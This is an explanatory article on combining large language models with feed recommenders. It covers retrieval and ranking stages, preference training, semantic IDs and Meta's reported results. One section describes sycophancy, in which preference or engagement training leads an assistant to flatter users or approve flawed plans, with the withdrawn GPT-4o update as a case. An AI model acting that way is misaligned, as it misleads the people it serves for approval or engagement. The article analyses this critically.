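# Merging large language models with recommendation systems: engineering problems and the risk of flattering, engagement-driven output

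## How feeds are ranked and how language models are trained

On January 28, 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was working on merging large language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects items (posts, videos, products, ads) from a very large stock and orders them for one user. A large language model, or LLM, is a network that learns to predict text and then, through further training, to answer people. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Meta AI run on LLMs. Engineers developed recommenders and LLMs largely separately, but they train both on people's reactions, mostly quick ones such as a tap, a pause in scrolling or a choice between two answers.

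In the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg called current recommenders "primitive compared to what will be possible soon" and said that feeds would come to serve each person's own goals, with content that helps people "improve their lives in the ways that they want". When an analyst asked about timing, he described merging language models with recommenders as "a somewhat longer-term research project". Gizmodo was less enthusiastic and expected "an Instagram feed of eerily targeted content".

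On the same call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, reported gains from the existing recommenders. Watch time on Instagram Reels had risen more than 30% in a year in the United States, changes to Facebook had lifted views of unpaid posts by 7%, and changes to Threads had lifted time spent there by 20%. None of these figures measures whether anybody came closer to a goal. The gains could still be consistent with the promise, since someone who wants to learn the guitar will probably watch more if their feed gets better at finding lessons. But watch time also rises when a feed merely becomes harder to put down.

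### What happens when someone opens the app

When someone opens a video app, the platform may have billions of items to choose from and little time to choose. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on the advertising system of the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, puts the usual limit at a few hundred milliseconds. No model can weigh billions of items carefully in that time, so platforms work in stages, as *MUSE* describes. They first narrow the selection with a search that needs little computation, then apply a more computationally demanding model to the items that remain.

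The cheap search is retrieval. One network turns the woman's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that places her near the items she is likely to want, and a second network does the same for every item in advance. Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, write the step as

C(u) = { i ∈ I : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ }

where I is the whole stock, f_u and f_i are the embeddings of the user and the item, sim is a measure of closeness, and τ is a cut-off. In practice the system searches an index for near neighbours, approximately and very fast, and keeps about a thousand candidates.

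Retrieval is fast because the second network computes each item's embedding before a user arrives, but this means it cannot use facts about a particular user and item together, such as how often the user has clicked on things with the same tag as a video. *OneMall* (2026), which describes the recommenders for the shopping business of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, leaves such facts to the later stage and reports that this makes the later stage's predictions far more accurate. The later stage can only reorder the items it receives, so it cannot recover a good item that retrieval missed. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) makes this point about document search, and it also applies to feeds.

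Ranking comes next. A larger model takes each candidate together with the woman's history and her circumstances (the hour, the device) and predicts several reactions at once, for instance whether she will click and how long she will stay. Raja and colleagues describe a common design in which one shared network feeds a separate output for each reaction, and training minimises a weighted sum of the prediction errors:

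L = λ₁·L_click + λ₂·L_dwell + λ₃·L_engage

Engineers set the λs, which control how much weight training gives to predicting each reaction. The feed's ranking also depends on a separate choice about how to combine those predictions into the single score that sorts the candidates. If a team decides that a minute of watching counts for more than a share, two videos can swap places even though the predictions haven't changed.

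A final pass adjusts the order. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation as the usual aims of this pass, in contrast to the ranking stage, which aims at engagement measures such as clicks and dwell time. The final pass keeps the woman from getting twenty bread videos in a row. It can push down near-duplicates and things she has already seen, and push up fresh posts.

The user might then watch one video to the end, skip another in under a second, and send a third to her sister. The platform logs each item it showed her, along with the features it had at the time and what she did, and each record becomes a training example. In Kuaishou's system, the model trains on each example once, and new examples keep arriving from the live service.

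The log is missing a lot because it records reactions only to what the recommender chose to show. If the woman finishes five bread videos today, the model becomes more likely to retrieve bread videos tomorrow, but it gets no data on the pottery video she might have liked better and was never shown. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the system's output shapes what users do, which then becomes its next training data. As a partial remedy, Raja and colleagues describe giving new or uncertain items some chance of appearing so that the system can collect reactions to them. This weakens the loop, though users usually get a few worse recommendations in the meantime.

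### Learning from similar users

Collaborative filtering, the classic recommendation method, uses only the record of who reacted to what, not the content of the items. If many people who finished a set of bread videos also finished one about restoring cast-iron pans, the next person who watches the bread videos will probably enjoy the pan video too.

Matrix factorisation does this with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item. Almost all of the table is blank, because each user has seen only a small fraction of the items. The method gives every user u a short vector p_u and every item i a short vector q_i, and predicts the user's reaction as their dot product, r̂_ui = p_u · q_i, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot products fit the filled cells, and the dot products for the blank cells are then the predictions.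 If each vector has two numbers, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and the pan video at (0.8, 0.3) give 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while the same user and a football clip at (0.1, 0.9) give 0.18. Nobody specifies what each number stands for, and it need not stand for anything a person could name.

On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* in April 2026, Zuckerberg said the company's feeds look at "statistical patterns of what types of people engage with what content". Modern recommenders also use tags, text and images, but they still rely heavily on the reactions of similar people, which creates two weaknesses.

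One problem is the cold start. A video posted a minute ago has no reactions, so it has no useful vector, and the same is true of a person who has just joined. The other is that the table doesn't show why someone watched. A nurse who watches a clip about insomnia because she treats it and a man who watches it because he can't sleep create the same entry, though different videos would help them next. A model that can read the clip and something of the person's purpose could in principle tell the two apart, which is the technical case for using language models.

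### How a language model learns to answer

A language model also chooses from a set of options, though a much smaller one. Its options are a fixed list of tokens (words or pieces of words), commonly tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

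The first stage of training uses enormous amounts of existing text. For each position the model predicts the next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that really stood there, which amounts to minimising

−Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

over the whole collection. To predict well across recipes, court rulings and chemistry papers, a network has to pick up a great deal about what the words refer to, and this is the knowledge that a table of clicks lacks. But a model fresh from this stage only continues text. Given a question, it may well carry on with four more questions, as a web page might. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers.

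After that comes preference training, which adjusts the model so that it gives answers people rate higher. In the standard recipe, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Since they cannot judge every answer the model will ever produce, developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores relate to the choices like this:

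P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before:

maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

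Here x is the request, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the earlier version. KL measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities are, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model only estimates people's preferences, and its estimates are reliable only for answers similar to those the raters saw. If training moves far from those answers, it can produce text that scores very highly but that no rater would like. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, and many now have other models do part of the judging, but training still relies on comparisons between answers.

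The reward model serves nearly the same purpose as the ranking model in a feed. Each predicts a human reaction, and the rest of the system acts on the prediction. But the ranking model predicts what a particular user will do, while the usual reward model predicts what a typical rater would choose. A language model also composes its output instead of choosing among existing items as a conventional recommender does, so training can lead it to any wording that earns a high score.

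### Flattery, and what the signals measure

Raters often have a minute or two to compare answers and no way to check the facts. An answer that agrees with them tends to seem right. If they pick such answers slightly more often than they should, the reward model scores agreement higher, and training then makes the language model more likely to agree. This produces sycophancy, in which the model agrees with, flatters or validates a user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. The best-known case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

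An assistant is sycophantic when its assessment changes with the user's opinion while the facts stay the same. This is different from being warm or polite. For example, a man might ask an assistant to check his plan for a café, which leaves out three months' rent. If the assistant praises the care he put into the menu and then tells him plainly that he loses money once the rent is included, it is being warm without being sycophantic. A curt "Figures correct, go ahead" contains no flattery, but it is sycophantic if the assistant approved the plan because the man sounded sure of himself. If the assistant would have overlooked the rent whoever was asking, the approval is a mistake rather than sycophancy.

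How sycophantic a system becomes depends partly on which user reactions it is trained on. Engagement is user behavior that a platform can count, such as clicks, watch time, replies, message length and return visits. Approval is what users say they like, whether in answer to a question or by tapping a button such as a thumbs-up. The two often differ. A person can watch clips until two in the morning and call the evening a waste, which is high engagement with low approval. A user who gives a one-line answer a thumbs-up and then closes the app for the day shows high approval with low engagement. Flattery can increase both, because people may like it and may also come back for more.

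Watch time and approval are both proxies, meaning measurable quantities that a team optimises in place of the thing it wants. A proxy can rise while the thing it stands for falls. Approval is closer to a person's considered judgement than watch time is, but the man with the café might well give the flattering answer a thumbs-up because he won't learn about the rent until the spring.

Companies usually decide whether to keep a change by running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a system to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the averages. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the change. But the test covers only what the team measured, and only while it ran. If the team measures sessions per user over two weeks, a version that tells people what they want to hear may win because it really does increase sessions.

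### Two directions of traffic

The first direction is to use language models in feeds. In January Li described plans for models that understand content more deeply and for new recommenders that use an LLM's general knowledge and reasoning to infer people's interests. Some of this is now in use. By July 2026, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), a language model was processing every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram. Such a model can help with the minute-old video, and perhaps with the nurse and the man who cannot sleep, but it does not by itself change what the ranking score rewards. A platform could use a better understanding of people's goals to serve those goals or to predict more accurately what will keep people watching.

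In the second direction, companies apply the methods of feeds to assistants: memory of the user, personalisation, advertising, and training on what users do. Li told investors in January that early tests of personalised replies from Meta AI had increased engagement, and Zuckerberg named subscriptions and advertising as ways to make money from the assistant. In April, after the company had moved Meta AI to a new language model, Muse Spark, Li reported a double-digit percentage rise in sessions per user. By October Meta had also launched Muse, an agent that shops and handles email, and Zuckerberg told investors that about 25% of its users engaged with it daily. Asianet Newsable reported in *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* that he put this at more than twice the level of Threads, a social feed, in its early days.

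Engagement measures such as the number of sessions are as ambiguous for an assistant as they are for a feed. A rise in sessions after a company introduces a new model could mean that the model is more useful, since people return to a tool that gives good answers, or that it is more agreeable company. The stakes are large, as Meta (2026) counted 3.64 billion people using its apps on an average day in September.

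So far, feeds have mostly decided what people see, and assistants have answered their questions. A merged system can do both for a person whose history it holds, and learn from that person's quick reactions as it does. The discussion below covers how each design choice in such a system affects what people are shown and told.

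## Choosing the language model's job

A team that wants a language model in its recommender first has to decide what the model will do. It can read posts and label them, describe a user's interests in words, rank candidates, generate the recommended items, talk with the user, judge outputs during training, or make the content. One product can combine several of these jobs, as Meta's apps already do. The choice largely determines the running cost, because a model that labels a post runs once for that post, while a model that ranks runs every time somebody refreshes the feed. The choice also determines how much of the model's work the user sees.

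### Three running videos

Suppose a runner strains a calf muscle but never tells her video app about it. Over the next week she watches three videos to the end: a physiotherapist's plan for alternating walking and running, another runner's diary of a first five-kilometre run after months off, and a clip on how to land more softly.

A click-based system records that she finished three videos. Most people who finished the same ones are probably healthy runners, so the system is likely to recommend marathon plans, race highlights and sprint sessions. But if enough earlier viewers of the physiotherapist's plan went on to watch calf exercises, collaborative filtering will find those exercises without representing an injury. This method works poorly when the videos are new, or when injured viewers make up a small part of a large running audience.

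A language model with access to the transcripts can recognize that all three videos suit someone returning after a layoff, and can connect this with strengthening exercises and reasons to avoid sprints for now. But the videos also suit a physiotherapist looking for material, a father whose daughter is injured, or a healthy runner who liked the diary. The model might infer a knee injury instead of a calf strain, or still treat her as injured in the autumn, when she is running again. An error in a click-based system leads to dull recommendations, but a language model can also put a false statement about her health into a profile that other parts of the system use.

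### Labelling posts and describing users

Labelling requires the fewest changes to an existing recommender. The model takes a post's text and images, or a video's transcript and some of its frames, and returns tags, a summary or an embedding. For the physiotherapist's video it might return "running, return after calf strain, beginner, calm tone". The ranking model uses these labels as extra inputs and still learns from clicks. It can learn that people who finish videos about coming back from injury tend to finish videos about calf strength, and apply this to a video uploaded a minute ago.

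Meta's widest reported deployment of a language model is for labelling content. In July 2026, it told investors that a language model processes every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram and labels each one on dimensions from topic to tone, and that the labels can be used for ranking, recommendation and enforcing content rules. The company was extending the process to more of Facebook and had begun using its own Muse models to classify and summarise videos. This coverage doesn't show how often the labels are right or whether anyone got a better feed, and Meta described the early Muse results only as positive.

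Li also said that more than half of the recommended content on Instagram Feed was less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier. She credited faster infrastructure and better modelling of new videos. Labelling may also have contributed, since labels help most with posts that have no reactions yet, but the language model's contribution is unknown.

A rough calculation shows why a company would begin with labelling posts. Suppose a language model uses 1,000 tokens to read a post once, and 50,000 people see that post. That is 0.02 tokens per viewing. If the model ranks the feed instead, suppose each refresh requires it to read 2,000 tokens of the user's history and 100 candidates at 50 tokens each, or 7,000 tokens in total. If the user looks at ten posts before the next refresh, ranking uses 700 tokens per viewing, 35,000 times as many. Engineers can reduce the gap by storing and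 reusing part of the computation, but the gap is very large to begin with. Labelling is less efficient for posts that hardly anybody sees, because each one still takes 1,000 tokens.

The runner would notice labelling only through its effects. New videos about her problem would reach her sooner, but she would occasionally see an irrelevant one, such as a comedy sketch about a limping jogger that the model had labelled as rehabilitation. Such an error affects everyone who might have seen the sketch, because the same label is used for all of them.

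The model describes a user by reading their history instead of a post and writing a short description of their interests, such as "returning to running after a calf strain, wants to manage five kilometres, prefers short practical videos". Retrieval can use the description as a search query, and ranking can use it as another input. If the system rewrites the description once a day, reading 2,000 tokens of history and writing 100 tokens, and the user sees 200 posts that day, the model processes about ten tokens per post viewed.

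The description can connect interests that the click history records separately, such as running and physiotherapy. An engineer can also read and check it, and a user could correct it, which nobody can do with a vector of 200 unnamed numbers. But a guess looks like a fact once the model has written it down. "Three videos about returning to running, possibly after an injury" would be a safer entry than "recovering from a calf strain", because it separates the evidence from the inference. Instagram's "Your Algo" page avoids some of the guessing by letting users write requests for their feed in plain language.

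Meta has published one result relevant to this job, from advertising. In July, it said that early pilots using language models to better understand user preferences had raised app-event conversions on Instagram by 1%. These conversions are actions, such as signing up or buying something, that people take in an advertiser's app and that the platform connects with an ad. Meta gave no test length, group size or margin of error with the figure. The increase suggests that the model helped match people with ads they acted on. It doesn't show whether users were glad of their purchases or whether the same approach would improve a feed of unpaid posts.

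### Ranking from a written prompt

In the ranking job, the model reads the user's history and a candidate item, both as text, and predicts the user's reaction. The best-known example is LinkedIn's model, described in *360Brew* (Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2025). It has 150 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and takes written prompts instead of the usual long list of hand-built features. Each prompt contains instructions, information about the member, the member's past reactions and the candidate item.

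The attraction was that one model could replace many. LinkedIn had separate models for tasks such as ranking posts and recommending jobs, each with its own engineers and features. 360Brew handled more than 30 prediction tasks, and the team reported that it matched or beat the production models without further training for each task. The comparison was done offline, on recorded user behaviour. A model that does well on such a test may still be too slow or expensive to serve a live feed.

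LinkedIn has since chosen a different design for its feed. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes the main ranker as a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes a member's sequence of past actions as input instead of a written prompt. LinkedIn's engineers had also tried rankers based on language models, but judged that the sequence model offered the best combination of live results and efficiency. This is evidence against making a text-prompted ranker the default for a large feed in 2026, but not against using one where there are fewer requests and each matters more, such as in job matching.

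Meta's results on Reels suggest a similar conclusion. In July Meta announced its largest ranking improvement on Reels from a single release, which raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Li attributed the gain to faster computation and a new architecture that uses a longer history of each user's behaviour. She mentioned it in the same part of the call as the news about language models but did not attribute it to one, so it is not evidence for merging the two technologies. A team considering a language model for ranking should compare it with what a longer click history would achieve for the same money.

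A rise of 0.15% means 15 extra sessions for every 10,000. If each of Instagram's two billion daily users opened the app just once a day, the release would add three million sessions daily. Li said that reshares and time spent had risen particularly strongly and called both signs of a better match between content and user. The company reported no measure of whether people valued the extra visits.

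A text-prompted ranker could compare the details of a video with the details of the runner's history. It could distinguish a gentle session for people returning from injury from one for beginners, even though both would be tagged "easy running". But it would still be trained to predict a reaction, such as finishing the video. If injured runners often finish sprint videos, perhaps because they miss sprinting, an accurate ranker will predict that she will too, and a feed that prioritizes videos she is likely to finish will put them near the top.

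### Generating the recommended items

A generative recommender reads the user's history and writes the identifiers of the items to show, token by token, instead of choosing from a list of candidates. Every item therefore needs a short code that the model can write, known as a semantic ID. Kuaishou's OneRec system works this way. Generation takes about the same amount of compute for a million items as for a billion, because the model never scores them one by one, but the model must run for each request. The advantage is that a single model can learn to find and choose items together, so a crude first search no longer filters out good videos before a better model evaluates them.

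Meta introduced such a system for ads in the second quarter of 2026. According to Meta, its Generative Recommender uses language models to predict the best ad from ad content and user preferences together, instead of scoring each possible ad separately. The company said it had put its first generative model into ad retrieval. It still described a separate model, GEM, for ranking ads, so the generative model has so far taken over only one stage of the process.

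The only published figure for the system comes from the third-quarter call in October. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Grows Revenue 26% Despite Massive Muse Operating Costs*, Li said that conversions in targeted audience segments had risen by nearly 2% since the tool's launch on Facebook feeds. That rise could have been measured in a controlled test or by comparing conversions before and after launch, and a before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of seasonal changes and other improvements to the ads system. The figure cannot be added to the 1% from the Instagram pilot, because the two cover different apps and audiences, and possibly different kinds of conversion.

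The equivalent for unpaid posts is still at the research stage. Meta said in July that it was developing recommenders with a language model at their core, along with foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many tasks) to recommend both posts and ads. It had further trained a large model on recommendation data and found that results improved predictably with scale, but it did not report any effect on users. If the shared models reach production, what they infer from the runner's three videos could help choose both her next video and an ad for compression socks.

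She would notice little about the change itself, since a generated list of videos looks like any other list.

### Judging outputs during training

A language model can also influence a feed without running while someone uses it. *S-GRec* (2026), a paper from Tencent, describes such a system for WeChat Channels, the short-video service inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. During training, a large language model reads a user's history and the items that a small generative recommender proposes, then scores how well the items fit the user. The small model learns from these scores and, once the system is live, serves users without the large one.

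The judge first assesses a proposed item on several separate aspects, giving evidence for each, then combines these assessments into one score with weights that depend on the user. The team fitted those weights to comparisons between pairs of items. For the runner, the judge might give a calf-strengthening video high marks for topic and lower marks for novelty, and her weights would determine how much novelty counts toward the score.

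Training then has to reconcile the judge with the platform's commercial aims. *S-GRec* uses a business reward, such as expected advertising revenue, as the main training signal and adds the judge's signal only where the two agree. If the calf video fits the runner better than the average proposal but would earn less, the small model is not trained to favour it. This rule protects the company from odd judgements by the language model, but it also means that those judgements count most where following them would not reduce revenue. The paper reports gains in clicks and sales in live A/B tests. The business reward favours these outcomes, so the tests show that the judge can help to improve them but leave open whether users were better served in other ways.

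The cost of this job grows with the number of training examples the judge reads, which the team can choose. A slow model is acceptable because nobody is waiting for an answer. The disadvantage is that the small model has to learn what it needs from the judge in advance, with no large model to consult when an unusual case comes up in the live service. If the judge consistently confuses calf strains with knee injuries, the small model may learn the same confusion, with no written explanation for an engineer to find.

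Meta also uses language model agents internally to evaluate content quality, detect trends and test changes to ranking. It reported that the number of launches from its ranking agents grew in the first half of 2026. That count measures how much engineering work the agents contribute, not the quality of the changes.

### Talking with the user

A conversational recommender takes a message, usually with some history, and returns a reply that may include items and reasons for choosing them. Its main advantage is that it can ask questions. Asking "Are you coming back from an injury, or just looking for easier runs?" would resolve in one exchange what the three videos leave uncertain. Users can also state constraints that clicks don't express, such as having only twenty minutes and no gym.

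Meta told investors in January 2026 that its work on understanding content would help Meta AI find relevant posts from across its apps and include them in replies. Businesses already use Meta's agents to recommend and sell. In July, Meta presented one such customer, Movida, a Brazilian car rental company whose WhatsApp agent helps people choose a vehicle, see the price and pay. Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp over one month than in the same period a year earlier, and said that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without a human. Meta selected this example, and the increase in bookings would include any growth Movida would have had without the agent. The 85% figure counts conversations that no employee had to join, so it could include some where the customer gave up.

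Conversation is expensive because the model has to run again for every message. An agent such as Muse costs more than plain conversation because it also carries out tasks. Zuckerberg described these agents in October as "very compute intensive to run", and AdExchanger reported that he expected their cost efficiency to improve tenfold within a year.

This is also the job where the user notices the model most. An assistant can tell the runner that she sounds ready for a race, while a feed can show her a race plan. If she writes that her calf feels fine and she wants to run ten kilometres on Sunday, the reply that pleases her may not be the one that protects her calf, so the choice of words matters as well as the choice of videos.

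### Making the content itself

The last possibility is to generate a new item for the user instead of finding an existing one. A language model can write a post or a script, and image and video models can produce the visuals. The runner might get a new video of exercises for her calf, in her language and at her level.

Meta has announced plans to add AI-generated content to its feeds. Zuckerberg told investors in January that people would open its apps to find an AI that could show them content or, in Meta's transcript, "even generate great personalized content for you". By July he was describing generated content as a third source for the feed, after posts from friends and followed accounts, and posts from other creators. He said on that month's call that the company's Muse Image and Muse Video models would provide a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". He gave no results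 for generated posts in feeds.

A more modest form is already common. Meta uses AI to dub videos into nine languages. It said in January that hundreds of millions of people watched such translations every day and that dubbing was increasing time spent on Instagram. A dubbed video still has a human creator and an original that people can compare with the translation, and its cost can be spread over a large audience.

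Fully personal content has none of these. If the system makes a video for one viewer, that viewer's attention has to justify the entire cost of making it. Collaborative filtering can't help either, because no similar user has ever seen the video, so the cold-start problem never goes away. A physiotherapist may point out bad advice in the comments on a public exercise video, but nobody else sees the runner's private one. A team could avoid some of these problems by generating videos for groups of users and reviewing them before release, but the videos would be less personal.

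### Matching the job to the circumstances

| Job | Where it fits | What drives the running cost | Where it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling posts | Many new items, a working recommender, and text or speech that explains the content | Number of posts | Items that few people see, or whose appeal is hard to put into words |
| Describing users in words | Long, varied histories, and users who can inspect and correct the description | Number of users and how often the description changes | Thin histories, or interests that reveal health or other private matters |
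| Ranking from a prompt | Short candidate lists, few requests, decisions that depend on detail | Requests × length of history and candidates | Large feeds with a limit of a few hundred milliseconds |
| Generating items | Very large stocks, and a team able to rebuild retrieval and item codes | Requests × number of items generated | Small stocks that a simpler model can score in full |
| Judging during training | Strict limits on live cost, and good examples against which to check the judge | Number of training examples judged | Needs that change faster than the team retrains the live model |
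| Talking with the user | Unclear needs, or purchases with several constraints | Number and length of messages | Casual browsing, where questions are a nuisance |
| Making content | Translation, or variants that many people will see | Number and length of items made | Advice that needs a responsible author, or costly video for one viewer |

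## Giving items names the model can write

When a generative recommender writes a video's name, the platform's software must be able to match that name to one particular video.

Titles use words a language model has already learned, but they don't reliably identify items. Hundreds of runners may have called a video "My first 5K", and a model can write a convincing title, such as "Calf strain: your first week back", for a video that doesn't exist. Catalogue numbers avoid the ambiguity but carry no meaning. Video 48,213,307 may show calf exercises and video 48,213,308 a wedding, so what the model learns about one number doesn't help it with the next. A team could instead give every item its own token, as if it were a word, but with a billion items and 1,000 numbers to represent each token, the vocabulary alone would need a trillion parameters. The token for a video posted a minute ago would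 also be missing from the training data, so the model would not have learned when to write it.

Semantic IDs are a compromise between the two. Software derives each ID from the item's content, using a small, fixed set of tokens. Similar items share some tokens, usually the first ones, so what the model learns about one video of calf exercises can carry over to another.

### From an embedding to a code

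The usual method, residual quantisation, starts from the item's embedding and a series of codebooks, which are numbered lists of reference vectors. The software finds the entry in the first codebook that lies nearest to the embedding, records its number as the first token, and subtracts the entry. It then does the same with the remainder and the second codebook, and so on:

r₀ = z
c_d = the k that minimises ‖r_d − e_d,k‖
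r_d+1 = r_d − (the chosen entry)

Here z is the embedding, r_d is the remainder at step d, e_d,k is entry k of that step's codebook, and c_d is the token.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. In this example, an item's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), and the first codebook contains a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The item lies 0.22 from a and 1.20 from b, so its first token is a. Subtracting a leaves (−0.1, 0.2). The second codebook contains c = (0, 0.25) and d = (−0.25, 0). The remainder lies 0.11 from c and 0.25 from d, so the second token is c and the item's code is "a c". Adding the two entries gives (1, 0.25), a rough copy of the original embedding.

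A second item at (0.95, 0.3) is also nearest to a. Its remainder, (−0.05, 0.3), is again nearest to c, so it also gets the code "a c". Engineers call this a collision. A third codebook might separate the two items, because their remainders still differ after the second step.

Four codebooks of 256 entries each allow 256⁴ codes, about 4.3 billion, and add only 1,024 tokens to the model's vocabulary. But different items start sharing codes long before the codes run out, because items cluster in popular subjects and leave most codes unused. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used three codebooks of 256 entries, enough for nearly 17 million codes, on catalogues of about 14,000 to 25,000 items. Between 1.3% and 2.5% of the items still shared a code.

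### From TIGER to YouTube

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative recommendation with semantic IDs in a system called TIGER. A text model turns a product's title, price, brand and category into an embedding of 768 numbers. One network shrinks this to 32 numbers, which are encoded as three tokens, each standing for an entry in a different codebook. Another network rebuilds the embedding from those entries, and training adjusts these two networks and the codebooks together to bring the result close to the original. A fourth token separates products whose first three tokens match, as in (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1).

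The recommender reads the codes of the products a person has reviewed, in order, and writes the code of the next one. Rajput and colleagues tested it on three categories of Amazon products, each with 10,000 to 20,000 items. They measured recall@10, among other things, which is the share of cases in which the ten suggestions include the product the person chose next. On beauty products, TIGER's recall@10 was 6.48%, almost the same as the best earlier method's 6.47%. But its recall@5 was 17% higher than that method's, so TIGER mostly placed the right products nearer the top instead of finding more of them. The meaning in the codes clearly mattered, because recall@10 on sports products fell from 4.00% to 1.16% when the team gave them random codes of similar length.

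Two years later, Google was using the approach on YouTube, with a corpus of billions of videos. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, describe a system that adapts Google's Gemini language models by training them further on text and viewing histories that contain semantic IDs. PLUM also changes how the codes are made:

- It combines several embeddings of each video, so the code can reflect pictures and sound as well as text.
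- The first codebook has 2,048 entries and each later one has half as many as the one before, since the later remainders contain less information.
- During training, the software randomly drops the later tokens, which forces the first few to give a usable description by themselves.
- Training also draws together the representations of videos that people often watch together, and pushes apart those of other videos.

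The last change had the largest effect on collisions. In a simplified test, 96.7% of videos had unique codes under the full design, and recall@10 was 14.4%. Without the data on which videos are watched together, these figures fell to 91.8% and 12.6%. YouTube uses that data only to train the network that makes the codes. The network then computes each code from the video's content, so the code doesn't change every time the video's popularity does.

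In live experiments, He and colleagues added PLUM's suggestions to the pool of candidates and compared the result with giving the best existing retrieval model the same number of extra places. Click-through rate, measured on a panel, rose 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. Satisfaction rose 0.06% and 0.39%, respectively. This comparison is fair because any retrieval model might help if it could add more candidates. It shows that PLUM is a useful addition to the older system, but not that PLUM could replace it. The published results don't include margins of error, which matter for a change as small as 0.06%.

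PLUM recommended a wider range of videos than the older model, with 95% of what it showed spread across 2.6 times as many long videos and 13 times as many Shorts. Viewers spent 28% less time on each long video it recommended but watched a 32% larger fraction of it, which suggests that PLUM favoured the shorter ones among the long videos. A team that judged the two models only on watch time per view would have preferred the older one.

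Semantic IDs are also useful without a generative recommender. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial on the technique, Google, Kuaishou and Meta have used them as input features in ranking models, where they help with new items.

### Allowing only codes that exist

Most combinations of tokens belong to no item, so a model can invent a code just as it can invent a title. Engineers prevent this with a prefix tree, which records every token that may follow each beginning of a code. At each step, the software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, whose codes are (1, 2, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 3). The first token has to be 1 or 3, because no code starts with 2. If the model writes 3, the next token must be 1, and the last can be 2 or 3.

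A recommender needs many suggestions, so the software usually keeps several partial codes at once and extends the most probable ones, a method called beam search. YouTube keeps 70. Keeping many codes makes the tree lookups slow. When Su and colleagues stored the tree in an ordinary processor's memory, the lookups added 31 milliseconds per token, although the target for the whole step was at most ten milliseconds. Rearranging the tree into tables that suit AI chips cut the added time to 0.033 milliseconds.

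The same tree can also enforce business rules. A shop can include only products in stock, and a video platform can include only recent uploads. YouTube used a tree of about 20 million videos from the previous seven days to supply extra candidates for a short-video feed. Views of videos from that period rose 5.1%, as expected, since the added source offered only those videos. The click-through rate rose 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.29%, so the benefit to users could be close to zero.

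Restricting the output guarantees that an item exists, but it doesn't make the item a good suggestion. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SIDScope*, ran a published TIGER-type model on 500 test cases and had it write 50 codes for each. The restriction reduced the number of invalid codes from 988 of 25,000 to zero, but the number of cases in which the right item was among the 50 codes rose only from 35 to 39, and Recall@20 stayed at 4.2%.

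### Shared and outdated codes

A valid code can still point to several items. TIGER's extra token gives each of them a separate code, but the token has no meaning, so the model has to memorise which item is 0 and which is 1. Alternatively, the system can leave the code shared and choose between the items afterwards, at random or by a rule such as taking the most popular.

Ding and colleagues tested such rules on beauty products with codes from GRID, an open toolkit for generative recommendation. In one group of 500 cases, the model wrote the right product's code 6.4% of the time, but the code belonged to that product alone in only 3.4% of cases. Choosing the most popular product among those sharing the code raised the hit rate to 5.8%. In a second group, the same rule raised it from 3.0% to only 3.6%. The rule also means that a less popular product sharing its code with a bestseller will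 never appear, a problem the hit rate doesn't measure. Among the least popular third of the products, 18% shared a code with another item.

Codes also go out of date. If someone deletes a video, the platform can remove its code from the tree. Retraining the codebooks is riskier, because the same tokens may then stand for different items than the ones the recommender learned. Ding and colleagues examined one published update that gave codes to 275 items that had none, but also changed the codes of 23.6% of the items that already had one. The new list of codes was complete, but the old model's recall on the new items stayed at zero until the team adapted the model to the new codes. A team should therefore release and test the codebooks and the recommender together.

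### Why new items remain difficult

Semantic IDs seemed to solve the cold-start problem. The software can compute a code from a new video's content before anybody has watched it, and the model may already know most of the tokens. Rajput and colleagues reported that TIGER could "easily perform cold-start recommendations". To test this, they removed 5% of the test items from the training data and compared TIGER with a search for products that had similar descriptions. TIGER did better, but it relied partly on an added rule. Whenever the model generated a code, the system also retrieved unseen products with the same first three tokens, up to a set share of the list.

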